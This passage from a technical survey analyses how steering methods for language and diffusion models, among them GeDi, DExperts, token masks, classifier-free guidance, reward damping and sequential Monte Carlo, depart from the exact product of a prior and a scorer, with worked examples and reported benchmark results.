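Krause and colleagues also found that on long texts the formula often gave every candidate token a probability of 0 or 1, which left no useful signal. They fixed this by replacing each likelihood with its t-th root, where t is the length of the text so far, but the result is no longer the Bayesian probability. GeDi's main advantage was speed. Two runs of the class-conditional model score the whole vocabulary, whereas an ordinary classifier needs one run per candidate token. Steering GPT-2 XL took 0.095 seconds per token, compared with 3.116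 for the Plug and Play method and 0.060 for the unsteered model.

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DEXPERTS*, use two language models without turning them into a classifier. They fine-tune an "expert" on text with the desired property and an "anti-expert" on text without it. The sampler works with logits, the numbers that a model exponentiates and normalises to get its probabilities. It adds α times the expert's logits minus the anti-expert's to those of the prior. In terms of probabilities,

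q(v | h) ∝ p(v | h) · ( p⁺(v | h) / p⁻(v | h) )^α,

where p⁺ is the expert, p⁻ the anti-expert and α the strength. Over a complete text, the factors multiply to (p⁺(x)/p⁻(x))^α, which is the scorer that the method implies. Renormalising at every token again makes the result a local product. There is one simple exception: if α = 1 and the anti-expert is the prior itself, the prior cancels and the sampler draws from the expert.

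Liu and colleagues trained the two models on online comments that annotators had marked as toxic or non-toxic. They generated 25 continuations for each of 10,000 harmless prompts. The probability that at least one of a prompt's 25 continuations was toxic, according to an automatic classifier, fell from 0.520 for GPT-2 Large to 0.128. Perplexity, which measures how unlikely a text is under a separate language model, rose from 25.45 to 32.41. Higher perplexity usually means less fluent text.

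### A value function for rewards

Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, trained a scorer to predict the average final reward of the texts that the prior would produce from a given opening. Call this average R(h). Their sampler uses

q(v | h) ∝ p(v | h) exp( λR(hv) ).

They give two ways to learn R. The first is FUDGE's method, in which the prior generates complete texts and the scorer learns to predict each text's reward from its prefixes. They prove that, under regularity conditions, this training converges to a stationary point of the error measured against the true R. The second can use texts from any source. Its training target for a prefix is the average of the scorer's predictions one token later, weighted by the prior's next-token probabilities, so the target still depends on the prior.

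Even with a perfect R, Controlled Decoding does not sample from the product over complete texts, because R averages r, while the exact value function averages exp(λr). Suppose the prior chooses evenly between two openings. One always leads to a reward of 1, and the other leads to 0 or 2 with equal probability. Both have an average reward of 1, so Controlled Decoding also chooses evenly. At λ = 2, the exact weights are e² ≈ 7.4 for the first opening and (1 + e⁴)/2 ≈ 27.8 for the second, so the product puts 79 per cent of its probability on the second. R does not account for later steps also steering towards the reward of 2. Mudgal and colleagues acknowledge that their token-level objective is more restrictive than the one over complete texts.

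Their main practical result comes from a different use of R, in which the sampler draws several short continuations from the prior, keeps the one with the highest R and repeats. This sampler matched the reward of best-of-n (drawing n complete responses and keeping the best) with up to ten times fewer candidates.

### Strength and the collapse of fluency

The local and global products also differ in how strength affects them. Over complete texts, strength doesn't affect a yes/no check. But the value function for an unfinished text is usually a fraction, so raising it to a power changes it. In the three-digit example, squaring the values 1/2 and 1/4 reduces the probability of 100 from the correct 1/3 to 1/5. Yang and Klein avoid multiplying their classifiers' log-probabilities by a constant, which they point out departs from Bayes' rule. GeDi and many later methods do use such a power.

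*Air-Decoding* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) found that the fluency of steered text falls rapidly once the strength exceeds a critical value, an effect it calls attribute collapse. The paper's explanation is that the scorer too heavily favours words that express the desired attribute over the ordinary words that a sentence needs. In the paper's example, a model has to continue "The painting" in a positive tone. The class-conditional models give "good" a probability of 0.1 in positive text and 0.01 in negative text, and give "of" 0.03 in positive text and 0.05 in negative text. Bayes' rule turns these into scores of 0.909 for "good" and 0.375 for "of", a ratio of 2.4. "The painting good" is ungrammatical, and at low strength the prior's preference for "of" prevents it. At a strength of 10, the scores are raised to the tenth power, so the ratio grows to about 7,000 and can outweigh that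 preference.

The exact product need not collapse this way. Suppose the two scores are the true probabilities that the finished text will be positive, a yes/no property. The exact value function then favours "good" over "of" by a factor of 2.4 at every strength, because many texts that continue with "of" also turn out positive. In this case the collapse is sampler error. With graded scores, the exact product also loses some fluency at high strength, and Zhong and colleagues' experiments do not separate the two effects.

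To remedy this, Air-Decoding replaces each class-conditional probability P with −1/ln P before applying Bayes' rule, which brings the scores closer together. The scores for "good" and "of" become 0.67 and 0.46. In tests of sentiment control, Air-Decoding produced the requested sentiment 96.8 per cent of the time with a perplexity of 26.7. GeDi and DExperts reached about 94 and 95 per cent, with perplexities of 169.9 and 52.0. Weakening the scorer alone would also have reduced the success rate, so the replacement must do more than that. Air-Decoding's control strength of 140 is not comparable with the strengths used in the other methods, because it applies to compressed scores.

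### Masks in current use

FUDGE, GeDi and DExperts now serve mainly as baselines in newer research on this kind of steering, some of which reuses FUDGE's method of labelling every prefix. Masks are in everyday use because programs that call a language model often need its answer in a fixed format, such as JSON, a standard notation for structured data. Dang and colleagues describe masking as widely deployed in commercial services, including OpenAI's programming interface. Özgü and colleagues list two open tools, XGrammar and Outlines, that supply masks to popular software for running language models.

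In 2026 Özgü and colleagues measured how far masking moves a real model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, from the product, using 14 small grammars for expressions about strings of bits. The bias was negligible for some grammars and severe for others. The KL divergence from the exact product to the masked distribution ranged from 0.006 to 0.522 and averaged 0.165. The same divergence is 0.06 nats in the three-digit example and 0.47 in the five-digit one.

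These figures may be too low. Özgü and colleagues drew 1,000 texts from the unconstrained model, kept the valid ones and compared the two distributions only on those. If masking gives too much probability to valid texts that the model rarely generates, the comparison misses most of that excess.

They also trained a small correction, SHIM, on 1,000 texts from the unconstrained model. It follows FUDGE's method, but its inputs are the candidate token and the parser's state rather than the text itself. The parser is the program that keeps track of the grammar, and its state includes its progress through an unfinished word. Two versions of SHIM reduced the average divergence to 0.035 and 0.038 and ran almost as fast as masking. Results on four database queries were mixed, and on one the divergence rose from 0.251 to at least 0.375.

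### Lookahead that can be computed exactly

Another approach replaces the prior, for the purpose of lookahead only, with a simpler model whose continuations a program can sum exactly. Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck (2025), in *TRACE Back from the Future*, use a hidden Markov model. Such a model moves at random between a fixed number of hidden states and writes one token in each, and its future depends only on its current state. They fit it once, to text generated by the language model. Their scorer is also simple: it gives each token u a weight w(u) between 0 and 1 and multiplies the weights,

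s(x) = w(x₁) · w(x₂) · … · w(xₙ).

Let B(k, a) be the average product of the weights of the next k tokens when the current state is a. With no tokens left, B(0, a) = 1. For longer continuations,

B(k, a) = Σ P(b | a) · m(b) · B(k − 1, b),

where the sum runs over the next state b, and m(b) is the average weight of a token written in state b. The program computes these values once and stores them. During generation it estimates the current hidden state from the text so far, averages the stored values accordingly and multiplies by the weights of the tokens already written. This gives the exact value function for the hidden Markov model, and the sampler uses it to steer the real language model.

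Generation with TRACE takes about 1.1 times as long as without steering, and fitting the weights for a new property takes about ten seconds or less. In a test like that of Liu and colleagues, TRACE reduced the probability of at least one toxic continuation from 0.254 to 0.026, while perplexity rose from 25.6 to 27.5. Weng and colleagues took most of their results for older methods from earlier papers. Those results are not directly comparable with TRACE's, because the unsteered model scored 0.520 in Liu and colleagues' test rather than 0.254.

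TRACE has two sources of error. The hidden Markov model continues texts differently from the language model, which causes sampler error. The scorer ignores word order and context, which causes scorer error. It can't even express "exactly one 1", because changing any 0 to a 1 multiplies its score by the same factor. The score therefore can't rise for the first 1 and fall for the second.

Dang and colleagues combine a hidden Markov model with a finite automaton, a set of states and permitted moves that accepts only valid texts. Their method handles rules such as "exactly one 1" and guarantees a valid text within a fixed length. Ordinary masks don't guarantee this, because they allow any opening that could be completed at some length, even if that length exceeds the limit. In a test with JSON and a limit of 128 tokens, about 5 per cent of masked outputs were invalid.

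The lookahead alone did not improve accuracy in their test on database queries. With a single candidate text, masking produced 59.8 per cent correct queries and the lookahead 56.2 per cent. The lookahead did better when the sampler carried several candidates and reweighted them to correct the remaining bias. With eight candidates, masking reached 67.2 per cent and the lookahead 69.1 per cent. The lookahead also made generation 3 to 10 times slower than unconstrained sampling, depending on the size of the hidden Markov model, whereas masking added 8 per cent to generation time.

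## What does guidance in diffusion and flow models sample from?

Guidance steers a diffusion model by adding the gradient of a scorer to each denoising step. This requires scoring noisy images, just as steering a language model requires scoring unfinished text. If the classifier is exact for noisy images and the guidance strength is 1, the finished images follow the product distribution. Practitioners usually use strengths above 1, where the sampler draws from a different distribution.

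### Denoising and the score

Let x₀ be a clean image and ε be standard normal noise in every pixel. A noisy version of the image is x = a·x₀ + b·ε, where a shrinks and b grows as the noise level t rises. Write p_t(x) for the distribution of noisy images when x₀ comes from the prior. To remove noise, the sampler needs ∇ log p_t(x), the gradient of the log-density, which points in the direction in which p_t increases fastest. Researchers call this gradient the score, but it is unrelated to the ratings a scorer gives.

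A network can learn the gradient by learning to denoise, because

∇ log p_t(x) = ( a·x̂₀(x) − x ) / b²,

where x̂₀(x) is the average of all the clean images that could lie behind x, weighted by their probability. A network that predicts the clean image with the smallest possible squared error predicts exactly this average.

Two kinds of sampler use the gradient. DDPM is stochastic and adds a little new noise after each step. DDIM is deterministic and adds none, so the starting noise alone determines the finished image. With exact gradients and very small steps, both draw from the prior.

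### From Bayes' rule to guidance

Suppose a user wants images of class c. Let p_t(c | x) be the probability that the clean image behind x belongs to that class. Bayes' rule gives p_t(x | c) = p_t(x)p_t(c | x)/p(c). The term p(c) does not depend on x, so it vanishes when we take logarithms and then gradients:

∇ log p_t(x | c) = ∇ log p_t(x) + ∇ log p_t(c | x).

Adding the gradient of a classifier turns a general image model into a model of one class without requiring the normalising constant. The classifier must work on images at every noise level. Classifier guidance multiplies the classifier's gradient by a strength w, with the aim of sampling from p(x)p(c | x)^w/Z.

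Ho and Salimans then removed the separate classifier. In their classifier-free guidance, one network learns to denoise both with and without the label or prompt, so it supplies ∇ log p_t(x | c) as well as ∇ log p_t(x). By Bayes' rule, the difference between the two is the classifier's gradient. Substituting it gives

w · ∇ log p_t(x | c) + (1 − w) · ∇ log p_t(x).

The unconditional version of the model serves as the prior, and the conditional and unconditional versions together imply the scorer p(c | x). At w = 1 the formula reduces to the ordinary conditional model. Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, report that almost all modern text-to-image diffusion models set w above 1, because images sampled at w = 1 tend to be incoherent and to ignore parts of the prompt.

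### Why a strength above one misses the product

Let s(x₀) be the classifier's probability for a clean image. To sample from the product p(x)s(x)^w/Z by denoising, we need the gradient of the product after noising. That density is

q_t(x) = p_t(x) · E[ s(x₀)^w | x ] / Z,

where E[· | x] averages over the clean images that could lie behind x. The average is the value function for a noisy image. Guidance uses

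p_t(x) · ( E[ s(x₀) | x ] )^w

instead. It averages first and raises to a power afterwards, which makes a difference unless w = 1.

Above w = 1, guidance gives too little weight to noisy images whose final s is still uncertain. For example, suppose two noisy images, A and B, are equally likely under the prior. A could come from either of two equally probable clean images, one with s = 0.9 and one with s = 0.1, while B can only come from one, with s = 0.6. At w = 2, the correct weights are (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41 for A and 0.36 for B, so the product favours A. Guidance squares the average s instead, which gives A a weight of 0.5² = 0.25 and B a weight of 0.36, so it favours B.

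*What does guidance do?* (Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point by noting that noising and multiplication do not commute, so noising a product of densities gives a different result from multiplying the noised densities. The problem affects both classifier guidance and classifier-free guidance. Bradley and Nakkiran remark that the flaw was already known but much of the literature ignores it.

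They measure its size in an example with an exact solution. The label c is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the output is c plus noise of variance 1. The prior has variance 2, and the outputs for c = 0 have variance 1. The product at strength w has variance 2/(w + 1). The stochastic sampler produces a variance of (2 − 2^(2−2w))/(2w − 1), and the deterministic sampler produces 2^(1−w).

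| Strength w | Product | Stochastic sampler | Deterministic sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.002 |

Both samplers use exact gradients here, so all of the missing variance comes from sampler error rather than from the network or the classifier. The size of this error depends on which sampler is used, although without guidance the choice makes no difference.

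In their other counterexample, the prior has two well-separated clusters, one for each class. A clean output almost certainly belongs to one class or the other, so the product at any strength above 1 is nearly the same as the requested cluster. But at high noise levels the clusters merge, and guidance pushes noisy outputs away from the other class. Bradley and Nakkiran simulated the stochastic and deterministic samplers with exact denoising. Both shifted the cluster's mean, and the deterministic sampler also made the cluster lopsided. Rescaling the product could not reproduce either result.

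They also prove that, in the limit of small steps, each step of the stochastic sampler at guidance strength w is equivalent to an ordinary denoising step for the conditional model followed by one step of Langevin dynamics at strength 2w − 1. Langevin dynamics repeatedly moves points slightly up a log-density gradient and adds noise, and after enough steps the points follow that density. Guidance takes only one such step at each noise level, which is too few for the points to follow the density. In the example with a single bell curve, setting w = 5 gives a variance of 0.22, close to the 0.20 of the product at strength 2w − 1 = 9, so the sampler behaves roughly as if the user had asked for almost twice the strength.

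### Samples at the edge of a class

If two classes never overlap, a correct classifier gives every clean image a probability of 0 or 1, so the product is the same at every guidance strength w. Chidambaram and colleagues prove that guidance can still push samples to the far edge of the class. They study a case where one class occupies an interval of positive numbers and the other occupies the mirror-image interval of negative numbers. With the deterministic sampler, the probability that a sample lies close to the outer end of its interval approaches 1 exponentially fast as w grows. The region where the samples gather narrows much more slowly, with a width proportional to 1/√(ln w).

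The bias toward the edge arises at the noisy stages, where points further from the other class are less ambiguous and the power w exaggerates the difference. The clean classifier doesn't favor the edge, since it scores every point in the class 1.

They obtain a similar result for two overlapping classes, which are bell curves centred on 1 and −1. For large w, guidance almost always produces a value above √w. The exact product also moves outwards, because points further from the other class score higher, but its peak moves only about as fast as half the logarithm of w.

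A guided sample first moves beyond the class and then returns to its edge. On the way, it passes through noisy outputs that are very unlikely under the prior, where small errors in the network's gradients do the most damage. Chidambaram and colleagues prove that for any nonzero average error, one can construct a case in which strong guidance leaves almost every sample outside the range of the prior, where the exact product has no probability. As a rule of thumb, they suggest the largest guidance strength at which samples do not overshoot and return. Errors in a separate classifier's gradients also cause problems, but those count as scorer error.

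A similar outward movement may explain the garish colours of strongly guided images. Stable Diffusion 3.5 removes noise from a latent vector, a list of numbers that represents the image in compressed form, and a decoder then turns the vector into pixels. In *Angle Domain Guidance*, Jin, Xiao and colleagues (2025) found that latent vectors grow larger in magnitude as guidance strength rises, and that larger vectors decode into more saturated images. They also prove that, for a prior made of several bell-shaped clusters, a sample from an outlying cluster ends up further out with guidance than without it when both start from the same noise.

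Their remedy rotates the predicted clean image towards the prompt and limits its length to √2 times that of the conditional prediction. In their example images, colours stay stable at strengths where ordinary guidance distorts them. But the rotation is based on an argument about the geometry of latent vectors, and it does not guarantee that the samples come from the product.

### Guidance for masked tokens

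Masked diffusion models generate text or other sequences of symbols by starting with all tokens hidden and revealing them in a random order. *What Exactly Does Guidance Do in Masked Discrete Diffusion Models* (He, Rojas and Tao, 2025) solves the guided process for sequences of one and two tokens, assuming exact probabilities.

With one token, guidance samples from the product at every strength. The token is either hidden or final, so no half-finished stage exists at which the classifier could be uncertain in a way that depends on the token. With two tokens, guidance misses the product. Rewritten in terms of the classifier, their formula multiplies the product probability of a text (x₁, x₂) by

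1/ρ₁(x₁) + 1/ρ₂(x₂), with ρ₁(x₁) = E[ s^w | x₁ ] / ( E[ s | x₁ ] )^w,

and then renormalises. Here E[· | x₁] averages over the second token, and ρ₂ is the same ratio with the second token revealed first. The ratio divides the correct weight of a half-revealed text by the weight that guidance gives it, so the error is the same as for noisy images.

For example, suppose both tokens are 0 or 1 with equal probability and are revealed in random order, and the class consists of texts with at least one 1. The product gives 01, 10 and 11 a probability of 1/3 each. If the first token revealed is a 1, the text is certain to be in the class, but if it is a 0, the probability is only 1/2. At w = 2, guidance therefore gives 11 a probability of 0.4 and the other two 0.3 each. As w grows, the probability of 11 approaches 1/2. All three texts belong to the class equally, but 11 is more likely under guidance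 because its first revealed token is always a 1.

He and colleagues also find that guidance suppresses outputs that the requested class shares with other classes. For one-token outputs, this is part of the intended shift, because the classifier gives such outputs a lower probability and the power w lowers it further. They found the same pattern in a small transformer trained on toy distributions. At high guidance strengths, their simulations became less reliable because the probabilities change very abruptly during sampling.

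### Mode collapse

Strong guidance makes images more alike, and *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains where the images gather. The paper describes the unconditional version of the model as a single broad bell curve, and the conditional version as several clusters of equal spread, all the same distance from the curve's centre. Most earlier analyses instead treat the prior as several clusters and the requested class as one of them. Pfrommer and colleagues argue that real models look different, because the unconditional version produces much poorer images than the conditional one.

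For this model they find the exact output of the deterministic sampler. Guidance multiplies each cluster's offset from the centre, and its variance, by w. It then reweights the result by a factor proportional to

exp( −‖z‖² (w − 1)/(2w) ),

where z is the starting noise that leads to the image, in units of the clusters' spread. The factor is largest for the image that the sampler would produce from no noise at all, so samples concentrate around that image. They also prove a limit on the concentration that holds at every strength.

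The larger offsets are mostly part of the intended shift. When the clusters are far apart, the exact product in this model also moves them to w times their original offset. But it keeps equally common clusters equally common, whereas guidance can change their shares, depending on which starting noises lead to which cluster.

Pfrommer and colleagues tested the prediction on the image model FLUX-Klein-9B. They chose prompts whose images split almost evenly between two versions at w = 1, such as a subject facing left or right. They generated images from 512 starting noises at each strength and sorted them with a vision-language model. The share of the version that appears in the zero-noise image grew with w, although the other version did not disappear. The exact product can also widen a small imbalance. In their model, a split of 52 to 48 becomes 72 to 28 at w = 12. But the exact product would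 favour whichever version was already more common, whether or not that version appears in the zero-noise image.

With some prompts, the network produces badly distorted images from zero noise, so the researchers removed only the coarse structure of the noise for the test. They describe their assumption of equal spread as unrealistic, since an unconditional model should be more varied than a conditional one. Any skew could also affect models other than guided samplers, because developers routinely train a single network to imitate a guided sampler, and Pfrommer and colleagues point out that the new network inherits the skew.

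### Steering towards a reward

For a reward, the correct weight of a noisy image is

h_t(x) = E[ exp(λr(x₀)) | x ].

Dandapanthula and Boffi start from a known method that adds ½σ_t² ∇ log h_t(x) to the model's velocity field, where σ_t is the amount of fresh noise in the underlying random process. The method samples exactly from the product only if σ_t is so large early on that the finished image does not depend on the starting noise. This requires σ_t to grow without limit at the very start, so practical samplers use weaker noise schedules. These introduce their own bias, with samples that move too little towards the reward and vary too much.

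The greater difficulty is h_t itself, an average over every clean image that might lie behind x. Practical methods draw k finished images from the model, given x, and average exp(λr) over those. Each draw takes extra computation, so k is small. With a single draw x̂₀, the logarithm cancels the exponential, and the steering term becomes the gradient of λr(x̂₀). Over many small steps the randomness averages out. For a smooth reward, the sampler then follows the gradient of

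λ · E[ r(x₀) | x ]

instead of log h_t(x). It averages the reward instead of its exponential, as Controlled Decoding does with text, so each step pushes as though no later step would push as well.

To measure the effect, Dandapanthula and Boffi take a bell-shaped prior with mean μ and variance v, and the reward −(x − a)², which is highest at a target point a. The output is a bell curve in both cases. Call the fraction of the distance from μ to a that the mean travels the pull. The exact product has

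pull = 2λv/(1 + 2λv) and remaining variance = v/(1 + 2λv).

With the one-draw estimate, and the noise schedule that makes exact steering correct, the sampler produces

pull = √(πλv) · e^(−λv) · erfi(√(λv)) and remaining variance = v·e^(−2λv),

where erfi(z) is 2/√π times the integral of e^(u²) from 0 to z. The variances below are shares of v.

| λ × variance | Exact pull | Estimated pull | Exact variance | Estimated variance |
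|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 1.08 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 1.26 | 0.14 | 0.002 |

The estimate does little harm when steering is weak. At λv = 1, the mean should move two thirds of the way to the target, but it overshoots the target by 8 per cent of the original distance, and the variance is less than half of what it should be. At λv = 3, the outputs are almost identical to one another.

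The problem would not be visible from the reward alone, because the estimate gets a higher average reward than the exact product. With v = 1, λ = 1 and a target one unit from the prior's mean, the average reward is −2 under the prior, −0.44 under the exact product and −0.14 under the estimate. However, the estimate is 1.15 nats from the prior, compared with 0.44 for the exact product.

The benefit of using more draws grows slowly. Dandapanthula and Boffi prove that k draws can move the sampler's output away from the one-draw result by at most a constant times √(log k). Going from 8 draws to 64 takes eight times the work but raises this limit by only 41 per cent.

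### Damping the reward

In the bell-shaped case, the exact steering term equals the one-draw term divided by 1 + 2λv_t, where v_t is the variance of the finished output given the current noisy one. This suggests a simple correction. The sampler keeps the single draw but replaces λ with

λ_t = λ / (1 + 2λv_t).

At the start v_t equals v, so if λv = 1, the sampler begins at a third of the full strength λ. As the noise disappears, v_t falls to zero and the strength rises to λ. Dandapanthula and Boffi call this reward damping. It needs no extra computation, and it recovers the product exactly if the prior is a bell curve with equal variance in all directions and the reward is quadratic.

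Reducing λ by a constant factor does not have the same effect. At λv = 1, multiplying λ by about 0.44 gives the correct pull of 0.67 but leaves a variance of 0.41 instead of 0.33. Damping also fails to correct flow map reward guidance, a related method that replaces the random draw with the one image the deterministic sampler would produce from x. With λ = v = 1, that method has a pull of 0.96 and a variance of only 0.002, and no schedule for λ corrects both.

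For a real image model, v is unknown and the variance differs across directions, so Dandapanthula and Boffi treat v as a setting to tune by hand.

### Choosing between separate clusters

Guidance can also fail to favor the cluster with the higher reward. Suppose the prior has two equal clusters, one on the left of zero and one on the right, and the reward is −R on the left and 0 on the right. The exact product puts 1/(1 + e^(−λR)) of the probability on the right, which is 0.88 for λR = 2. Guidance leaves it at 0.50 for any number of draws. The reward is flat on both sides of zero, so its gradient at a finished output is zero and the steering term vanishes. The true h_t(x) does have a slope, because moving a noisy output to the right makes it more likely to finish there.

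This reward is an extreme case, but the difficulty also arises with smooth rewards. A draw from the model usually lands in the cluster closest to the current noisy output, so a distant cluster contributes almost nothing to the estimated gradient, however high its reward. The exact average includes that cluster, whose exponentiated reward can outweigh its small probability. In a test with a smooth reward centred near the right-hand cluster, however, guidance sent more than half of the samples there.

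Best-of-n can choose between clusters because it compares finished outputs. In the two-cluster example, it picks an output from the right-hand cluster unless all n fall in the left, so the right-hand cluster's share is 1 − 2^(−n). Three outputs give 0.875, close to the product distribution's 0.88 for λR = 2. Four give 0.94 and eight give 0.996, so a larger n can move the share further from the correct value. The formula does not contain λ, so n has to be chosen to match how strongly the user meant to steer.

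### The checkerboard and FLUX.1 experiments

Dandapanthula and Boffi trained a small model to draw points uniformly from the 18 filled squares of a checkerboard, and steered it with λ = 10 towards a smooth reward that peaks at one point. They compared the results with exact samples from the product, obtained by rejection sampling. The exact samples had a total variance of 0.457, while guidance gave 1.930 with one draw and 1.397 with eight. The estimate leaves too little variance for a single bell curve, but here it left about four times the correct amount with one draw, because many samples stayed in squares far from the peak. Combining damping with best-of-n brought the samples much closer to the product.

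They then steered FLUX.1-dev, a text-to-image model with 12 billion parameters. One reward measured how blue an image was. Ordinary guidance made the pictures very blue, but a painter and her candles vanished from one scene, and a fox lost its orange fur in another. A second reward measured the brightness of a circle in the top right corner compared with the rest of the image, and guidance brightened the circle by removing a welder from the scene. With damping, the images stayed recognisable and still had high rewards. Damping brought similar improvements with ImageReward, a model trained to predict which images people prefer.

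This evidence is largely visual. The comparisons show four images per condition, and the damping setting varied from 0.05 to 0.15 between prompts. The sampler also departed from the theory by rescaling every steering gradient to the same length and applying guidance at only five steps. The rescaling itself has a slight damping effect.

One FLUX.1 experiment does have numerical results. The prompt described a diner with a neon sign reading "ECLIPSE DINER", and the reward came from a vision-language model that judged whether the word "ECLIPSE" was clearly legible. The table gives that model's average probability of a clear sign over 20 images per method.

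| Method | One image | Best of 4 | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.781 | 0.885 | 0.904 |
| Guidance, one draw | 0.626 | 0.840 | 0.901 |
| Guidance, eight draws | 0.776 | 0.881 | 0.910 |
| Guidance, one draw, damped | 0.826 | 0.887 | 0.914 |

Dandapanthula and Boffi describe the undamped result as reward hacking, but its average reward is lower than without guidance. With damping, a single image scored a little higher than an unguided one, but the difference was smaller than the uncertainty in the unguided score. When the user picks the best of 16 images, all four methods score within about 0.01 of one another, so selection accounts for nearly all of the improvement over a single unguided image. The experiment can't show how close any method came to the product, because nobody can compute the product for FLUX.1. The exact results hold for bell-shaped priors or mixtures of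 them, mostly with quadratic rewards. Whether damping brings a large image model closer to its product remains untested. Other samplers correct guidance by carrying several weighted candidates through the denoising steps.

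## Which samplers come close to the product, and what do they cost?

Rejection sampling draws exactly from the product, but with a yes/no check it needs an average of 1/Z draws per accepted output. It also works with a classifier if the sampler accepts each draw x with probability s(x)^w and otherwise tries again. The average number of draws per accepted output is again 1/Z, where Z is now the prior's average of s(x)^w.

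In the earlier prior, 90 per cent of outputs score 0.5 and the other 10 per cent score 0.9. At w = 10, rejection sampling from this prior needs 28 draws per accepted output. Dividing every score by 0.9, the highest score, reduces this to about 10 draws without changing the product. A reward needs similar rescaling because an acceptance probability can't exceed 1, so the sampler needs an upper bound on the reward.

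With a yes/no check, the product is log(1/Z) nats from the prior, so the number of draws per output grows exponentially with the divergence, as Lipkin and colleagues point out. A product 10 nats from the prior takes about 22,000 draws per output.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws N complete outputs, called particles, from a proposal distribution ℓ that is easy to sample from. It keeps every particle and corrects the proportions by giving each one the weight p(x)s(x)/ℓ(x). It then picks one particle with probability proportional to its weight.

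A token mask is a convenient proposal because the weight is found by multiplying the normalisers along the text, which the program has already computed. In the three-digit example, where a valid text has exactly one 1, sampling with the mask gives 001, 010 and 100 with probabilities 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. Their weights are 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4. Probability times weight is 1/8 for each text, so the weights restore the equal probabilities of the product. The average weight is 3/8, which is Z.

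This correction is exact only in the limit of many particles. With one particle, the weight has no effect because there are no other weights to compare it with, so 100 keeps its probability of 0.50. The probability falls to 0.42 with two particles, 0.37 with four and 0.35 with ten, while the correct value is 0.33.

Ten particles are enough here because the mask is only 0.06 nats from the product. Loula and colleagues note that the number of particles needed for a good approximation grows exponentially with the KL divergence from the product to the proposal. If the prior is the proposal, importance sampling therefore takes about as much computation as rejection sampling. Importance sampling saves computation only when the proposal is closer to the product than the prior is.

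### Sequential Monte Carlo

Importance sampling finishes every text before the weights have any effect, even if a text went wrong in its first line. Sequential Monte Carlo uses the weights during generation. It starts with N empty texts of equal weight and repeats three steps:

1. **Extend.** The sampler adds a token from the proposal to each unfinished text.
2. **Reweight.** It multiplies each text's weight by a correction for the new token.
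3. **Resample.** It draws N texts from the current set, with replacement and in proportion to their weights, and then makes the weights equal again.

Resampling makes several copies of promising texts, which can continue differently, and drops poor ones. In the three-digit example, half the particles start with 0 and half with 1. At the second digit, the normaliser is 1 after a 0 and 1/2 after a 1, so resampling leaves two thirds of the particles starting with 0, which is the correct share. At the third digit, all the normalisers are 1/2, so the proportions stay correct.

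The method can use both fast and slow scorers. A fast scorer, such as a grammar check, can test every possible next token, so the method uses it to mask the proposal. A slow one, such as running a program on a test case, rates only the token the sampler chooses. If S(h) is the slow scorer's score for the text so far, h, then adding token v multiplies the weight by the normaliser and by S(hv)/S(h).

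Over a complete text, these ratios cancel and leave only the final score. A poor rating of unfinished text therefore wastes particles but doesn't change the distribution that the sampler approaches as N grows, whereas in a local product it would permanently distort the result. However, if a text that could have succeeded gets a score of zero, the sampler removes it for good.

### Tests on code, queries and molecules

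Loula and colleagues tested the parts of this method separately on four tasks, with 10 particles. In the first, the model wrote a planning problem's goal in a formal language, and the compute-heavy scorer simulated a correct plan to see whether it reached that goal. In the second, the model wrote drug-like molecules as strings, and a program checked whether the unfinished molecule was chemically valid. In the third, the model wrote Python code for data analysis, and the scorer ran the unfinished program and looked for errors. In the fourth, the model wrote database queries, and the scorer checked that each column belonged to the right table. The results table gives accuracy for every task except molecules, where it gives a standard drug-likeness score.

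| Method | Goals | Molecules | Python | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior alone | 0.063 | 0.132 | 0.213 | 0.531 |
| Grammar mask | 0.086 | 0.189 | – | 0.559 |
| Mask and weights | 0.083 | 0.228 | – | 0.597 |
| Mask and expensive scorer | 0.289 | 0.392 | – | 0.581 |
| Mask, expensive scorer and weights | 0.257 | 0.404 | 0.346 | 0.618 |
| All of these with resampling | 0.419 | 0.577 | 0.407 | 0.620 |

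The Python task had no grammar mask because the model already wrote grammatical code. Correcting the mask's bias helped most on the query task and made little difference on the goal task. The compute-intensive scorer and the resampling helped more than this correction. Loula and colleagues suggest that masks may distort the model's distribution less on these tasks than on ordinary prose.

In three of the four domains, the full method let a small model beat models more than eight times its size. Some of this advantage comes from information that a language model doesn't have on its own, most clearly in the planning task, where the scorer had access to a correct plan. The extra computing time was modest, rarely above about 30 milliseconds per token for the slower scorer. In three domains, sequential Monte Carlo did at least as well as importance sampling with ten times as many particles.

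Loula and colleagues then asked whether methods that came closer to the product also gave better answers. On one typical problem per domain, they ran each method 100 times and estimated log Z − KL(m‖q), where m is the method's output distribution and q is the product. Since log Z is the same for every method on a given problem, a higher value means a smaller divergence. Without the weight correction, outputs were significantly further from the product in all four domains. Resampling brought them closer in the Python and planning tasks. These differences broadly matched the differences in accuracy.

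Four problems are a small sample, but a second comparison covered the whole test sets. There, a particle's relative weight predicted its score better under the more complete methods. For molecules, the correlation rose from 0.22 with only the mask and its weights to 0.83 with the full method, while for queries it was about 0.81 with both. All the compute-intensive scorers in these tests checked something closely related to correctness, so a distribution closer to the product was also likely to contain more correct answers.

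McCurdy, Vigly and colleagues (2026) used the unmodified prior as the proposal in *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo*. They steered small models to use a requested construction, such as "enjoy" followed by a verb ending in "-ing", in conversation with a language learner. Unfinished replies gained weight if a quick search found the word "enjoy", and a parser checked the complete ones. For a model with half a billion parameters, the share of replies with the right construction rose from 58 to as much as 98 per cent, according to an automatic judge. The program always returned the particle with the highest weight, which suits a language tutor but means that the replies are not samples from the product.

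### Cheaper checks and better proposals

Computing the normaliser for a mask requires a program to check every token in the vocabulary at each step, often more than 100,000 tokens. Lipkin and colleagues' adaptive weighted rejection sampling checks only the tokens it draws. It draws a token from the prior and, if the token fails the check, removes it and draws again from the rest. The first token to pass is an exact draw from the masked distribution.

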